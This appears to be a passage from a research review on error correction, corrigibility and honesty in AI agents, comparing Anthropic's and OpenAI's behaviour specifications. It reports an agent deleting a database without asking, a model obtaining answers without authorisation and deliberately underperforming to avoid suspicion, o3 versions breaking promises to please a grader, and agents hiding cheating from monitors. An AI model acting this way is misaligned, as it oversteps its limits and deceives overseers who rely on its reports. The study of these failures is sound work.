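The recovery rate depended heavily on whose mistakes the training data contained. In a smaller experiment by Bu and colleagues, training on 100,000 steps from human demonstrations gave a recovery rate of 10.4 per cent. Replacing a tenth of those steps with people's corrections of their own mistakes raised the rate only to 11.5 per cent, while replacing them with agents' corrections of agents' mistakes raised it to 19.5 per cent. Li, Phuong and Tan's results on admissions support the same conclusion. However, when 30 per cent of the data showed reconsideration,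 agents completed fewer ordinary tasks than when none of it did.

The test tasks did not appear in the training data, so the skill carried over to new tasks. Bu and colleagues did not test whether it carries over to new kinds of error, because they covered as many kinds as possible in training and held none back. Their score counts finished tasks, but agents in *SecondChance* often finished a task without fixing the error.

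Planting mistakes in good demonstrations takes fewer resources. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) describes a variant that inserts a wrong action and its correction before one of an expert's steps, then trains the model to take the expert's step. That step is the same with or without the inserted mistake, so the model learns to continue after a correction but doesn't have to work out what the mistake changed or how to undo it.

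### What developers ask for

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic does this in *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), and OpenAI does it in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Take special care before destructive actions, and keep choices reversible where possible | Control side effects, and prefer actions that are easy to reverse |
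| Reporting its own misconduct | Stop and address any rogue behaviour, and report it without being asked | Report any violation of instructions afterwards, if asking beforehand was impossible |
| Accepting correction | Do not undermine correction, retraining or shutdown, but object openly if need be | Follow a ranked chain of command, and pursue no goals beyond the instructions |

Under both companies' approaches, an order to reverse finished work would count as an instruction from a principal. The companies differ more in the character they want an obedient model to have. In a discussion of *Claude's new constitution* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter reported that several acquaintances preferred OpenAI's approach. They worried that Anthropic gives its models long-term goals, which could lead a model to conclude that it must subvert human control for the greater good. This is the same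 problem as with the converted records. However, a model that only obeys would not help customers whose supplier orders it to hide the damage.

These documents are statements of intent, and behaviour has to be measured separately. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how closely models follow OpenAI's document. The experiments in *SecondChance* offer a rough outside check, and in them two OpenAI models differed greatly in how often they corrected errors. Three months after Anthropic's constitution appeared, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's database without asking anyone first. One incident cannot show how often Claude departs from the constitution, but it shows that publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it.

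### Correction as the only training target

Potham and Harms want to train a model solely for corrigibility, whereas the two companies combine it with other aims. Their proposed methods include fine-tuning on example stories, reinforcement learning with a formal score for corrigibility, and feedback from other models that apply written principles. They would then repeat the training on models with 7 billion to over 70 billion parameters to test whether corrigibility persists in larger models.

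The examples use an invented word, "anapartistic", because models already associate "corrigible" with ethics and long-term planning. In one example, an agent teaches itself English to understand its principal better, then offers to do its best to forget the language if this was a mistake. In another, the principal orders an agent to throw away all the food in a pantry, but the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. The second agent is not anapartistic, because it pursued something other than its principal's power to correct it.

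Potham and Harms hope that a model trained this way would try to become more corrigible, so that small flaws in the training would shrink over time. Their paper is a research plan and reports no experiments. One of its methods needs a formal score, which Harms's faulty formula cannot provide. Hudson's experiments are the closest test, but they tested a different design and did not require a model to undo anything.

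### Pleasing the grader

Any agent trained with a grader may learn to please the grader instead of to be honest. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards honesty. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders value honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed.

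Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's influence grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Tests of coding style, which had no moral stakes, showed a similar rise on average, though its size varied by test. The late version often made its choice explicit in its reasoning.

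An agent like this would disclose an error when it expected a grader to reward disclosure. When working in a company, it might conclude that nobody was grading it. Its estimate of *q* would then be close to 0, and the range in which disclosure is the better choice would vanish. Adding more varied training examples may not help, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants earns full reward on those too. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which the model got unauthorised access to the correct answers and then handed in a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

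The versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures reflect what reinforcement learning for capability can produce, and released models may differ. The late version kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Even an agent that only wants to please its grader will report errors if it expects checks to continue after deployment, so regular audits would help whatever its motives.

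Li, Phuong and Tan's method needs no grader because the model learns by imitating examples. Barak and colleagues use a grader, but it works without an answer key, so they could include confessions in every kind of training task. The model would then be less likely to learn that honesty matters only in safety tests. A model that could reliably tell training from real use could still learn to be honest only in training.

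Developers can also look for concealment with a second monitor that they never use in training. Hochberg shows that, if the two monitors differ only in how well they detect concealed cheating, the second will flag more cases by:

(second monitor's detection rate − first monitor's detection rate) × (share of tasks with concealed cheating)

Suppose 8 per cent of tasks contain concealed cheating, and the first monitor catches 10 per cent of it while the second catches 60 per cent. The second monitor will then flag 4 percentage points more tasks. The difference is zero if the cheating has stopped, but also if the agent has learned to evade both monitors equally well. The second monitor should therefore rely on different evidence, such as the state of the files instead of the agent's account of them.

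Højmark and colleagues' method could test disclosure more directly. Researchers could lead one copy of an agent to believe that graders reward reporting errors and another to believe that graders punish it, then give both the same damaged database. If both copies report the damage equally often, their honesty does not depend on what they believe graders reward.
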